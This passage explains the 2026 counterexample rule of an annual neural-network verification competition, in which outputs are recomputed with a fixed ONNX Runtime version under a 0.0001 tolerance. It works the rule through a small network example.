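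This was a mistake in the program's logic, so safe rounding or exact arithmetic would not have prevented it. Proof certificates would have exposed it, because no valid certificate exists for a class that really can win.

### The 2026 rule for counterexamples

The annual verification competition also has to decide how to treat borderline counterexamples. In earlier years, a counterexample could violate the constraints of a query by a small amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that this in effect changed the query, because a property that holds for the original inputs may fail for a slightly larger set. One tool could then prove the property while another returned a counterexample, and both would count as correct.

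Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and ignore any output the tool reported. If the computed output also satisfies its constraints exactly, they accept the counterexample as correct and reject other tools' claims that the property holds. If the output violates its constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers do not use its counterexample to reject other tools' claims.

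For the small network with r = 0.5999997, s stays just below 1.2 and the property holds. The competition would reject (0.6, 0) as a counterexample because it lies just outside the permitted box. The input (0.5999997, 0) is inside the box, and its output is only 0.0000006 below 1.2. A tool that returned this input as a counterexample would therefore earn full points, as would a tool that proved the property.

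Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise for this reason. Tools can no longer enlarge the set of inputs, but the rule does not penalize them for tiny differences in how they compute the network. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so a borderline counterexample could be accepted on one version or processor and rejected on another. Fixing the version makes the competition's verdicts reproducible, but they still depend on the software.
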